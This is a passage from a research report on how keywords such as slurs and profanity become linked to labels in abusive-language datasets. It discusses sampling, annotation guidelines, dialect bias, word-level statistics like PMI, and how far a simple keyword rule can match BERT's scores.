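A better test is to sample posts that already have labels in different ways. Razo and Kübler (2020) did this in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, using two collections from contests on the data science platform Kaggle. One has 312,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the other has about 1.8 million from the Civil Comments platform. The Wikipedia collection already included extra posts by users blocked for personal attacks, so a random draw from it amounts to boosted random sampling. Razo and Kübler assumed the same was true of Civil Comments.

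They drew samples of 20,000 posts from each collection, either at random or by searching for topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". In Civil Comments, they also tried searching only for "Trump". They then looked for keywords from a list of 151 that native speakers had checked.

| Collection | Sampling | All posts with a keyword | Abusive posts with a keyword | Other posts with a keyword | Odds ratio (own calculation) |
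|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 19% | 64% | 15% | 10.3 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 28% | 65% | 25% | 5.5 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 17% | 32% | 15% | 2.6 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 23% | 39% | 21% | 2.4 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 23% | 39% | 20% | 2.6 |

Searching by topic raised keyword intensity in both collections. It barely changed the odds ratio in Civil Comments, as Yin and Zubiaga's account would predict, but almost halved it in Wikipedia because it brought in many more harmless posts with keywords.

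Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method, and their classifier's scores differed more between the two collections than between sampling methods. On random samples, its F1 for abusive posts was 0.66 for Wikipedia and 0.34 for Civil Comments, while switching to a topic search lowered these scores by 0.14 and 0.05. But each collection came with its own labels, so some of the gap between them could come from annotation. The search also used topic words rather than slurs, so the experiment doesn't test a search like Davidson's.

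### Instructions and definitions

The guidance that annotators received also differed, particularly on what to do about swearing.

| Dataset | Annotators | Guidance on keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Founta | Crowd workers, five per tweet | The definition of "abusive" mentions profanity |
| Davidson | Crowd workers, at least three per tweet | An offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech |
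| OLID | Crowd workers, two or three per tweet | Any profanity makes a tweet offensive |
| AbuseEval | Experts, who relabelled OLID's offensive tweets | Profanity counts as abuse only when it attacks someone |

In OLID, the link comes partly from the definition of "offensive", which includes profanity. A worker who follows the guidelines has to label "I had a damn good day" (an invented example) as offensive, so keywords would predict the label even if every worker read every tweet carefully.

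The wording of Founta's definitions is a more likely cause of its strong link between keywords and labels than when they were written. In the pilot, workers saw a definition that described abusive language as "using profanity". Yin and Zubiaga attribute the link to brief definitions that the team developed while it was already collecting labels, but the team did this only in the pilot rounds, which used 300 tweets. It had settled on four labels before the main task began.

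The workers' backgrounds may also have contributed to the link. They came from 114 countries, with 48% from Venezuela and only 10% from the United States. Many of them probably read English as a foreign language, and a familiar swear word is easier to recognise than sarcasm or a coded insult. This explanation is a guess, since Founta and colleagues did not compare labels by country.

Davidson's chi-squared is low mainly because so few of its tweets lack a keyword. Yin and Zubiaga instead attribute its low keyword dependence to the instruction not to judge tweets by their words alone. But that instruction was specifically about hate speech, so workers could follow it and still label every tweet with a swear word as offensive. The instruction may help explain why keywords separate normal tweets from offensive ones in Davidson much better than from hateful ones.

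AbuseEval allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same tweets as OLID. Caselli and colleagues relabelled them using a decision tree, with questions such as whether a tweet is intelligible and whether the insult appears only inside a quotation. Dictionary words were less strongly linked to the new labels than to OLID's.

OLID's workers had marked 1,361 of the 1,713 offensive tweets that became "not abusive" (79%, own calculation) as targeted insults or threats. Most of these label changes therefore came from different judgments about whether a tweet attacked someone, not from the removal of untargeted swearing. The definition and the annotators changed at the same time, so comparing the two sets of labels can't separate their effects.

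The experts also relabelled only the tweets that OLID's crowd workers had marked offensive, so the crowd workers alone decided which tweets with keywords counted as normal. Yin and Zubiaga say AbuseEval is moderately keyword-dependent because its guidelines are clearer, but those guidelines could affect only the boundary between abuse and offensive language.

Hiring experts is not a reliable remedy. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a finding that non-experts are more likely than experts to label text as abusive, but *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites other work in which both groups showed similar biases.

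### How three datasets label a reclaimed slur

Many Black Americans use the word "n*gga" for friends or people in general, although it remains offensive when outsiders use it. Yin and Zubiaga found a tweet labelled "hateful" in the Founta dataset that used a form of the word in this reclaimed way while giving advice about whom to avoid. They report that similar tweets in the Davidson dataset are consistently labelled offensive, such as one about someone "obsessed" with a partner. In AbuseEval, Caselli and colleagues labelled "N*gga we're going next week" as not abusive because, without context, it could have been either a threat or ordinary talk between friends.

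A handful of tweets is weak evidence, but in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found the same contrast across both of the larger datasets. They trained simple classifiers that give each word a weight for each label. In Founta, the words with the highest weights for "hateful" were "n*gga" and its plural. In Davidson, harsher racist and homophobic slurs predicted hate speech.

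However, Davidson's workers mostly labeled uses of the reclaimed word as offensive instead of hateful; they did not treat the word as harmless. This does not affect keyword dependence when the two classes are merged, as in the odds ratios for whole datasets.

### Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect

The reclaimed slur is common in African American English (AAE), a dialect many Black Americans use. Sap and colleagues used a program to estimate, from each tweet's words, how likely it was to be in AAE. This probability correlated with the offensive label in Davidson (0.42) and the abusive label in Founta (0.36). The correlations could arise because annotators misread the dialect, or because the AAE tweets these teams collected really were ruder.

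To see whether annotators were responsible, Sap and colleagues asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of 110 workers saw only the text. A second group of 143 also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third group of 81 saw the text and the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Each group judged every tweet five times. Workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether a tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

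| "Yes" answers for AAE tweets | Text only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the average rating for "offensive to anyone". For "offensive to you", only the information about race had a significant effect. The tweets did not change, so at least part of the association between AAE and offensive labels comes from how people annotate.

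The workers' instructions also explained that certain words, including "n*gga" and the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE. This makes the experiment more relevant to keyword dependence, because it suggests that explaining how a community uses a word can change labels. But the effect of the dialect tag alone is therefore unknown. Sap and colleagues also raise the possibility that some workers simply wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and note that three quarters of the workers were white.

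The published results don't separate AAE tweets with keywords from those without, so they can't show how much an odds ratio or Cramér's V would fall. Fewer "offensive" labels also don't necessarily mean better labels. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that giving annotators this kind of information can sometimes strengthen their biases instead of reducing them.

Those biases vary from person to person. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's beliefs with their ratings of anti-Black posts, AAE and vulgar language. According to Sabadin, Harding and Kingston's summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black posts and more in AAE. A dataset's labels therefore depend partly on who annotated it.

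### Experiments on the labelling task

Later experiments confirm that task design affects labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task on hate speech and offensive language. The share of posts given each label differed considerably between versions, as did the predictions of models trained on the resulting labels. Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than a comparison of finished datasets, which differ in their posts, annotators and definitions.

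The effect of the definition alone is less clear. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reviews earlier research on human annotators and finds no study that changed only the definition. In one study it covers, giving people a definition of hate speech did not improve their agreement. In another, guidelines with different levels of detail produced significantly different labels, but more detail didn't necessarily help.

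Language models make this kind of experiment easier, because the same model can label the same texts twice with only the definition changed. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) ran it on three models and six concepts in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. Since any change in wording might alter some labels, they also measured the effect of paraphrasing a definition. A competing definition always changed more labels on average than a paraphrase did.

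This is evidence that definitions influence labels, at least when the annotator is a language model. It doesn't show that definitions explain keyword dependence, because a new definition could change as many labels among posts without keywords as among posts with them. Testing that would require labelling the same posts under definitions that treat profanity differently and calculating the odds ratio for each set of labels.

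### Keywords are more common in offensive language than in abuse

Some of the link would remain even with random sampling and excellent annotation, because whether language is offensive depends largely on its wording. In Founta, 87% of offensive tweets contain a keyword, compared with 54% of abusive ones. In AbuseEval, the figures are 41% and 26% (own calculation).

The mix of abuse and offensive language in a dataset therefore affects its keyword dependence. Abuse makes up 63% of the abusive and offensive tweets in AbuseEval, 15% in Founta and 7% in Davidson (own calculation). Yin and Zubiaga suggest that this pattern arises because keyword searches find offensive language more easily than abuse. A simpler explanation, at least for the gap between AbuseEval and the other two, is that their definitions differ, since only hate speech counts as abuse in Founta and Davidson.

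If Founta had the same mix of abuse and offensive language as AbuseEval, and the share of tweets with keywords stayed the same within each class, its odds ratio would fall from 53 to about 22 (own calculation). That is still three times AbuseEval's ratio of 7. The mix can account for much of the difference, but the rest must come from sampling, annotation and the texts themselves.

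## Which words carry the link, and are they shortcuts or real evidence of abuse?

Odds ratios and Cramér's V treat all keywords alike, although "f*ck", an ethnic slur and "bird" have little in common. To find which words account for the link, researchers score each word separately against the labels. A high score shows that the word and a label tend to occur together in that dataset. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the data or real evidence of abuse.

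A few words may account for most of the link between profanity and abuse labels. *Investigating the role of swear words in abusive language detection tasks* (Pamungkas, Basile and Patti, 2022) cites an earlier study in which seven words, including "f*ck", "sh*t", "b*tch" and "n*gga", made up about 90% of all swearing in a sample of tweets.

### Pointwise mutual information

The usual score for a single word is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

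PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the share of posts that contain word w and have label c, p(w) is the share that contain the word, and p(c) is the share that have the label. A PMI of 0 means no link between the word and the label, and each additional point doubles how often they occur together relative to chance.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are abusive and a swear word appears in 100 posts, 60 of them abusive. Abusive posts containing the word make up 6% of all posts, three times the 2% (10% × 20%) expected by chance. The PMI is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, about 1.6.

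A misspelled name that appears in only one post, which happens to be abusive, has a ratio of 0.001 / (0.001 × 0.2) = 5 and a PMI of 2.3, the highest possible score for this label. The name therefore outranks the swear word, even though a single post is very little evidence. If the dataset contained 5,000 words that each appeared once, about 1,000 of them would get the maximum score by chance.

One remedy is to ignore words below a minimum count, but the cutoff is arbitrary. Another is to multiply each PMI by p(w, c), so that frequent combinations count for more. The swear word then scores 0.095 and the name 0.002. *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) also reweights its scores to favour strong links, and sets negative scores to zero because they are unreliable in small datasets.

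### The competency test

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a significance test that takes both frequency and association into account. It starts from the assumption that no single word should give any information about the label. For each word, the test asks whether the observed labels differ from that ideal by more than chance would allow:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

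Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those cases with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one divided by the number of labels, or 0.5 for two labels, which suits a balanced dataset. If only 20% of posts are abusive, a p₀ of 0.2 makes more sense, and Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the argument works equally well with this change.

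In the example above, the swear word has a z of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.04 = 10, and the misspelled name has a z of 2. Testing thousands of words will produce some high values by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. It is about 5 (own calculation) for a vocabulary of 28,000 words, as in one of the datasets that Gardner and colleagues analysed. The swear word is well above this threshold. Even a word that appears only in abusive posts would need at least seven appearances to pass.

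The z-test corrects PMI's bias towards rare words but, like chi-squared, can give common words high scores even when their link to a label is weak. With 10,000 occurrences, a word would pass if 22% of its posts were abusive, compared with 20% overall. In Gardner and colleagues' analysis of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, "for" and "to" had the highest scores for one label. Weak links can still affect a model's predictions. When the team gave trained models a single word as input, the models rated the associated label between 2 and 15 percentage points more likely for high-scoring words than for low-scoring ones. But z alone can't distinguish a strong link from a weak one in a large dataset, so it is best to report it alongside PMI or the share of the word's posts that are abusive.

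Gardner and colleagues also use a simple model to show why collecting more data doesn't help. In the model, a word appears equally often under both labels, but the person collecting posts discards a share r of the harmless ones that contain it. Among the remaining posts with the word, 1 / (2 − r) are abusive. Discarding half of the harmless ones raises the abusive share from 50% to 67%, and collecting more posts the same way doesn't change that. The sentiment filter in Founta's boosted sample probably had a similar effect.

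Both PMI and the competency test can miss words that matter. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tried both on film reviews, some of which included a rating such as "8/10" that revealed the label. One of the top five words by PMI was a number. The competency test had no numbers in its top five, though ratings did appear in its top ten. They also point out that statistics about a dataset can't show whether a trained detector uses a word. Using a method that traces predictions back to words in the training posts, they found that punctuation such as exclamation marks was a misleading cue in the Davidson dataset, which a search for slurs would have missed.

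### Identity terms, slurs and profanity in Founta

Scoring groups of words is a compromise between scoring every word separately and scoring all keywords together. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, sorted a word list into three groups by hand and measured how strongly each group was linked to the labels in the Founta dataset. They left out spam and merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one label, "toxic", which covers 37% of the remaining tweets.

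| Word group | Examples | Tweets with such a word | Correlation with "toxic" | Share of these tweets labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral identity terms | "gay", "female", "Muslim" | 4% | 0.04 | 47% |
| Slurs and other possibly offensive identity terms | "queer", "n*gga" | 4% | 0.26 | 98% |
| General profanity | "f*ck", "sh*t" | 25% | 0.67 | 94% |

The last column is this report's own calculation from the published correlations and group sizes, so its figures are approximate.

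A Founta tweet with a slur is at least as likely to be labelled toxic as one with a swear word. Profanity has a much higher correlation with toxicity, and accounts for more of the overall link, because it is about six times as common. For two yes-or-no variables, this correlation is the same as Cramér's V, so it also depends on how common the words are. Slurs appear in so few tweets that their correlation could not have exceeded 0.27 even if every one of those tweets had been toxic (own calculation).

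Neutral identity terms are only slightly more common in toxic tweets than in non-toxic ones. They are not keywords as defined here, but a detector that learns to associate them with toxicity may flag people for mentioning who they are.

The type of slur also affects which label a post gets. Yin and Zubiaga sorted their Hatebase slurs by the kind of group they refer to. Ethnic slurs are more common in abusive tweets than in offensive ones, most clearly in Founta, where they are about five times as common in abusive tweets as in offensive or normal ones. The difference is small in AbuseEval, and in Davidson many ethnic slurs also appear in normal tweets. Gendered slurs are more common in offensive tweets than in abusive ones in all three datasets, and they seldom appear in normal tweets.

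This pattern probably reflects the annotators' attitudes as much as the words themselves. Davidson and colleagues found that their workers tended to see racist and homophobic tweets as hate speech but sexist ones as merely offensive. Yin and Zubiaga suggest that this mirrors attitudes in Western societies, and note that European legal definitions of hate speech most often centre on race, followed by religion and sexual orientation. If so, a detector trained on these labels would learn to treat gendered slurs as less serious, a social judgement that other annotators might not share.

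### Authentic and spurious words

Zhou and colleagues started from a list of bad words, which can only reveal links that someone already suspected. Ramponi and Tonelli instead calculated PMI for every word in four hate speech datasets, from Reddit, Twitter, the lightly moderated social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They chose datasets that were not collected mainly through keyword searches. Their Twitter data is the Founta dataset with spam removed.

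| Source | Among the ten words most strongly linked to hate speech |
|---|---|
| Reddit | pieces of "r*tarded" and "f*ggot", "b*tch", "gay", "women", "f*cking" |
| Twitter | a piece of "n*gga", "hate", "RT", "idiot", "Trump", "ass", "people" |
| Gab | "white", "Jews", "Islam", "Muslim", "women", pieces of slurs |
| Stormfront | "n*gro", "white", "black", "Jews", "race" |
| All four, averaged | "white", "black", "Jews", "hate", "women", "people" |

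Some entries are pieces of words because the software splits rare words into parts. The table leaves out fragments such as plural endings.

Only one ordinary swear word, "ass", is in the top ten in the Twitter row, although Zhou and colleagues found that profanity had by far the strongest link in the same dataset. This is because Ramponi and Tonelli were looking only for hate speech, so they counted Founta's many "abusive" tweets, which contain most of the swearing, as non-hateful. Profanity in Founta is therefore strong evidence of rudeness but poor evidence of hate speech, so any claim that a word is "predictive" needs to specify the label.

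Ramponi and Tonelli then had two annotators label the 200 words with the highest average scores. The annotators labeled a word "authentic" if it was potentially hateful and "spurious" if there was no obvious reason for it to predict hate speech. They also marked whether each word referred to a minority identity.

| | Identity-related | Not identity-related |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | "b*tch", "n*gro", "f*ggot", "n*gga", "r*tarded" | "hate", "dumb", "stupid", "disgusting", "kill" |
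| **Spurious** | "white", "black", "Jews", "women", "Muslim" | "people", "country", "illegal", "bunch", "kids" |

The two authentic groups and the spurious identity terms roughly match the three groups of Zhou and colleagues. The new group consists of words unrelated to identity or insults that predict the label because of when, where or how a team collected its posts. A clear example is "RT", which marks a retweet and ranks third on Twitter but drops out of the top ten when the scores are averaged across platforms. Wiegand and colleagues found a similar problem with topic words such as "football" in another Twitter dataset.

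The scheme helps identify words that may be shortcuts, and both teams later tested ways of reducing the influence of such words. But the annotators judged words out of context, even though they saw five example posts for each. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 before discussion and 0.83 afterwards. Counting "n*gga" as authentic may be the most questionable decision. Ramponi and Tonelli explicitly include reclaimed slurs in that group, and a piece of this word has the highest score for hate speech in their Twitter data.

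### Is every link between a word and a label an artifact?

Researchers call a link between a feature and a label an artifact, or a spurious correlation, when they think a model should not rely on it. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, arguing that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals praise, but it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader works out the meaning from the whole sentence.

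The argument also applies to slurs. People quote them, object to them, joke with them and recall being called them, so no slur is enough on its own to determine whether a post is abusive. By this standard, a good test set would contain each slur equally often in abusive and harmless posts. A detector could then do well only by using the rest of the post.

Gardner and colleagues concede that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately, but they object to it as a test of understanding. Stating the purpose therefore resolves much of the dispute, because someone who runs a moderation queue wants accurate decisions on the posts that arrive, where slurs and abuse may well go together.

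Eisenstein objects that the strict view puts very different kinds of words in the same category. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might be correlated with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein suggests removing only the links where a word predicts the label but changing the word would not change the label.

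He also shows that it would be unrealistic to require that no word be informative about the label. Even a toy language with a few sentence patterns meets this requirement only if negated and plain statements are equally common under both labels. Every extra grammatical rule adds further conditions, and almost any natural collection of text would fail to meet them.

Eisenstein's substitution test gives sensible results for many words when applied to abuse. In the invented post "RT my neighbour is an *sshole", deleting "RT" leaves the insult unchanged, but replacing "*sshole" with "genius" removes it. So "RT" is a shortcut, and the swear word is part of what makes the post abusive.

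Whether a swear word is a shortcut or real evidence can depend on how the dataset defines its label. Removing "damn" from "I had a damn good day" changes the correct label under OLID's guidelines but not under AbuseEval's, which require an attack. A detector that flags the sentence has therefore learned OLID's definition correctly, even though that definition is a poor fit for finding attacks.

Identity terms are only partly spurious signals. Hate speech has to target a group, so mentioning one is relevant evidence, but which group is mentioned is not. Replacing "Jews" with "Muslims" in a hateful sentence should not change its label, but replacing it with "printers" should. The need for a target may explain why "Jews", "black" and "women" score highly on average across four platforms, even though most posts that mention them are presumably harmless.

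### How often are slurs and swear words abusive?

If slurs and swear words are strong evidence of abuse in themselves, most uses of them should be abusive. If the link is purely an artifact, abuse should be no more common in posts that contain them than in other posts. Datasets that label each use of a word can test only the first prediction.

| Source of the posts | What annotators judged | Abusive or derogatory |
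|---|---|---|
| OLID training tweets (Pamungkas and colleagues) | 1,511 uses of swear words | 41% |
| OLID test tweets (same team) | 66 uses of swear words | 27% |
| An earlier dataset of vulgar tweets (same team) | 1,000 uses of swear words | 20% |
| Reddit (Kurrek and colleagues, 2020) | 39,811 comments with one of three slurs | 52% |

The percentages are own calculations from the published counts.

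The first three rows come from one project, whose three authors judged whether each swear word helped to attack someone. They labelled a use abusive only if the writer meant to insult a person or group, so swearing for emphasis, humour or relief did not count.

Even swearing that seems aggressive is often not abusive by this standard. Crowd workers had previously sorted the 1,000 vulgar tweets by the function of the swearing and marked 127 uses as expressing aggression. Pamungkas and colleagues judged only 66 of those abusive. One of the others was "My b*llshit radar is on full force today", which has no target.

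The choice of swear word gives some indication of whether its use is abusive. When the same team trained a simple classifier to predict abuse, its F1 was 0.68 with all features and 0.56 without the identity of the word. No other group of features made nearly as much difference. Some swear words therefore seem to be better evidence of abuse than others, although even the full classifier made many mistakes.

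Slurs turn out to be hostile more often than swear words, but less often than their reputation might suggest. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, collected Reddit comments containing a slur for gay men, one for Black people or one for transgender people. Pairs of annotators from different backgrounds labelled each comment, and the authors settled disagreements. The slurs for gay and transgender people were derogatory in about 59% of comments, and the slur for Black people in 38%. Most of the rest were quotations, discussions of the word, memories of being insulted, sarcasm or objections to the slur. Another 1,998 comments used one of the words in an unrelated sense, usually the transgender slur as short for a car's transmission. Only 553 comments, or 1.4% of the total, were reclaimed uses.

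These shares depend heavily on where the comments came from. Kurrek and colleagues included communities that support the targeted groups as well as hostile ones, because a random sample would have contained few examples of some kinds of harmless use. The share across Reddit as a whole could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

In Gardner and colleagues' test with p₀ at 0.5, the three slurs together have a z of about 6 on this corpus. That is enough to count as an artifact, even though derogatory and other uses are almost evenly balanced. The slur for Black people alone has a z of about −28, which makes it significant evidence that a comment is *not* derogatory (own calculations). This result mainly reflects which communities the team chose, so it doesn't show that the word is friendly.

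The corpora lack a comparison with posts that contain no slur or swear word, but a rough calculation can provide one for swearing. The study mentioned earlier found a swear word in 7.73% of tweets, and a fifth of the tweets in the vulgar sample were abusive. If both rates hold for tweets in general and 3% of all tweets are abusive, about 1.5% of tweets without a swear word would be abusive. Tweets with a swear word would then be about 13 times as likely to be abusive as tweets without one (own calculation). Flagging every tweet with a swear word would catch around half of all abusive tweets, and four out of five flags would be wrong.

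These inputs come from different samples and use different definitions, so the figures could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Even with that much error, swearing and abuse probably do go together outside the datasets, so collection and annotation don't fully explain the link. But most swearing doesn't attack anyone, so a detector that treats a swear word as proof of abuse will usually be wrong.

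### Real evidence that a detector can overweight

The most defensible position is that a slur or swear word is real evidence of abuse, but a detector can give it far too much weight. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) formalizes this view by separating features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label depends on, but only in combination with the rest of the text. A model can safely ignore the first kind but needs the information in the second, which the paper argues is more common in language tasks.

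The Founta dataset shows how much excess weight a detector might give to slurs. About 98% of its tweets with a slur or similar term are labelled toxic, while about half of Kurrek and colleagues' comments are derogatory. The comparison is loose, since the word lists differ and Founta's labels also cover rudeness without an attack. But training on Founta would do very little to teach a detector to use context beyond the slur, because so few of the tweets containing one are harmless.

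Pezeshkpour and colleagues call a feature an artifact if it is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the posts the detector is meant to handle. Researchers can test a word for this by gathering posts from several communities in different ways and comparing, within each set, the share of abusive posts among those with and without the word. If the difference disappears or reverses, the word is a shortcut. If the difference persists but varies in size, the word is evidence whose weight should depend on context.

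Slurs seem to belong in the second group. In the Reddit corpus, the share of derogatory comments was high in communities that Kurrek and colleagues had identified as hostile, roughly half in general discussion forums, and small in mostly supportive ones. In *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022) contrast two comments containing the transgender slur, one mocking a suicidal person in the forum CringeAnarchy and the other complaining about a failing gearbox in a forum for Honda owners. They report that giving classifiers information about the community improved accuracy and reduced false positives, as one would expect if the same word is stronger evidence of abuse in some communities than in others.

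A word that predicts hate speech consistently across samples can still be a shortcut. "Jews" and "women" predict it on several platforms in Ramponi and Tonelli's data, so they would pass a check that compared only those platforms. The check also needs samples from places where the people a word refers to talk among themselves. Eisenstein argues more generally that identifying a harmful correlation requires some knowledge of the subject, not just statistics.

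The check also needs trustworthy labels, which are hard to get for reclaimed slurs. Kurrek and colleagues rechecked 100 comments labelled derogatory in a forum where transgender people parody hostility towards them. When they also considered each writer's history and the whole conversation, they changed 44 of the labels. The corpus may therefore overstate how often slurs are derogatory, at least in communities that use a lot of irony.

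Even members of the targeted group often disagree about whether a slur is derogatory. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judge 300 posts, each containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. The annotators called the use derogatory in 58.5% of their judgements. Agreement on that question, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.19 to 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two of the three slurs, annotators were generally less willing to report a post when told to assume the writer belonged to the group. Many of these posts may have no single correct label unless the reader knows who wrote them.

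Reclaimed uses are also scarce in most collections. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (2026) describes a contest in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian posts. In one version, teams could also use the users' biographies. According to one entrant's paper, *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), the data contained far fewer reclaimed uses than other uses. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer language models and moderation systems on the 300 posts, and none reliably agreed with the community annotators.

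## How much of a detector's test score can keywords explain?

Comparing a trained model with a rule that checks only whether a post contains a keyword gives an estimate of how much keywords could contribute to the model's score. On Founta, the rule improves on guessing by about two thirds as much as the neural network BERT does. The share is about a third on AbuseEval and close to zero on Davidson. These figures change with the lexicon, the labels and the measure.

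### A detector with one rule

The rule labels a post offensive if it contains a keyword and normal if it doesn't. It needs no training, and the counts Yin and Zubiaga published are enough to score it. In Founta, 31,945 tweets contain a keyword and 23,755 of those are offensive, so the rule's precision on offensive language is 0.74. Its recall is 0.87 and its F1 is 0.80. On normal tweets, its F1 is 0.92. It never predicts abuse, so its F1 on abusive tweets is 0, and its average F1 across the three classes is 0.57.

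Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on the same three datasets. BERT first learns from a large amount of ordinary text, and researchers then train it further on labelled posts. The scores below are averages over eight trained copies.

| Macro-F1 with three labels | AbuseEval | Davidson | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the largest class | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
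| Keyword rule | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| BERT | 0.634 | 0.752 | 0.738 |
| Rule's share of BERT's gain over guessing | 36% | 6% | 65% |

All rows except BERT's were calculated for this report. The last row is the rule's gain over guessing divided by BERT's gain over guessing. For Founta, that is (0.574 − 0.270) / (0.738 − 0.270), or 65%.

The 6% for Davidson is low because almost every tweet in the dataset contains a keyword. The rule therefore labels almost everything offensive, which is also the best single guess for all tweets. BERT's score could still depend heavily on which slur or swear word a tweet contains, a difference the rule doesn't use. For example, "bird" and an ethnic slur both count as keywords, but they suggest very different labels.

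The 36% for AbuseEval is probably too low as an estimate for slurs and profanity in general, because the lexicon misses about half of the offensive tweets in which a hand search found such words. Macro-F1 also limits the rule's score to at most 0.67, even with no mistakes on the other two classes, because the rule never predicts abuse. Predicting abuse instead of offensive language whenever a keyword appears would lower the score on AbuseEval to 0.38 (own calculation).

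### Does BERT use the same cue?

The comparison has two weaknesses. The first, a minor one, is that the rule was scored on whole datasets and BERT only on held-out test posts. The rule isn't trained on the posts, so its score on a random test split should differ from its whole-dataset score only by chance.

The more serious problem is that two detectors can get the same posts right for different reasons. Given the invented post "you f***ing idiot", the rule flags it because of the swear word, but BERT might flag it because of "idiot" or because an insult follows "you". The 65% for Founta is therefore the share of BERT's gain that a model could get from keyword presence, but BERT may have achieved that gain some other way.

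To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change the text and see whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run on any text. The method keeps patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data, then checks whether the trained model predicts that label too often for texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the method measures how much the prediction changes.

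They first tried this on pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from the other. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10, but removing it had no reliable effect on BERT or RoBERTa, a similar model, so even a strong link doesn't always affect a model.

The result was different for toxic comments from the Civil Comments platform. The program found ten patterns, including derogatory language and several identity terms, and both models relied on all ten. By default, the edits removed all the patterns in a comment together, so we can't tell from this test how much derogatory language mattered on its own. The method may also miss some kinds of reliance. None of the 13 patterns it could test in sentiment data affected BERT, even though words of praise and blame matter there, probably because an edit that keeps the meaning has to replace one word of praise with another. Similarly, replacing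 a slur with a different insult might leave a prediction unchanged even if the model depends heavily on insulting words.

### Why F1 on the abusive class can mislead

Many papers merge abuse and offensive language into one positive class and report F1 for that class. The keyword rule can then get a very high F1 on a dataset where it is nearly useless.

| Own calculations, abuse and offensive language merged | AbuseEval | Davidson | Founta |
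|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the merged class, keyword rule | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| F1 on the merged class, flagging every post | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Macro-F1, keyword rule | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1, best single guess | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

On Davidson, the rule's F1 on the merged class is 0.91, but a program that flags every tweet scores the same. Both do well because 83% of the tweets are abusive or offensive. The rule correctly clears only 171 of the 4,163 normal tweets, and F1 on the merged class doesn't count correctly cleared tweets. The rule's score falls to 0.49 under macro-F1, which does count them.

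On AbuseEval, by contrast, the keyword rule has a lower F1 on the merged class than flagging every tweet, because it misses most of the offensive tweets. But it correctly leaves 94% of the normal ones unflagged, and its macro-F1 is much higher. A keyword baseline is therefore informative only when compared with a guessing baseline on the same measure.

### Word lists in the OffensEval contests

The OffensEval contests allow a more direct comparison, because word-list systems and neural networks labelled the same test tweets. *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Pedersen, 2020) describes Duluth, a 2019 entry that used a list of 563 words. Each word had appeared in at least two sources, which included online blacklists and frequent words from offensive or hateful training tweets.

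The list scored a macro-F1 of 0.73 and ranked 57th of 103, beating the two classifiers that Pedersen trained, which scored 0.68 and 0.69. All three systems had an accuracy of 80%. The list flagged 190 tweets, 62 of them wrongly, while the first trained classifier flagged 91, 11 of them wrongly. The list had the higher macro-F1 because it found 128 of the 240 offensive tweets, and the classifier found only 80.

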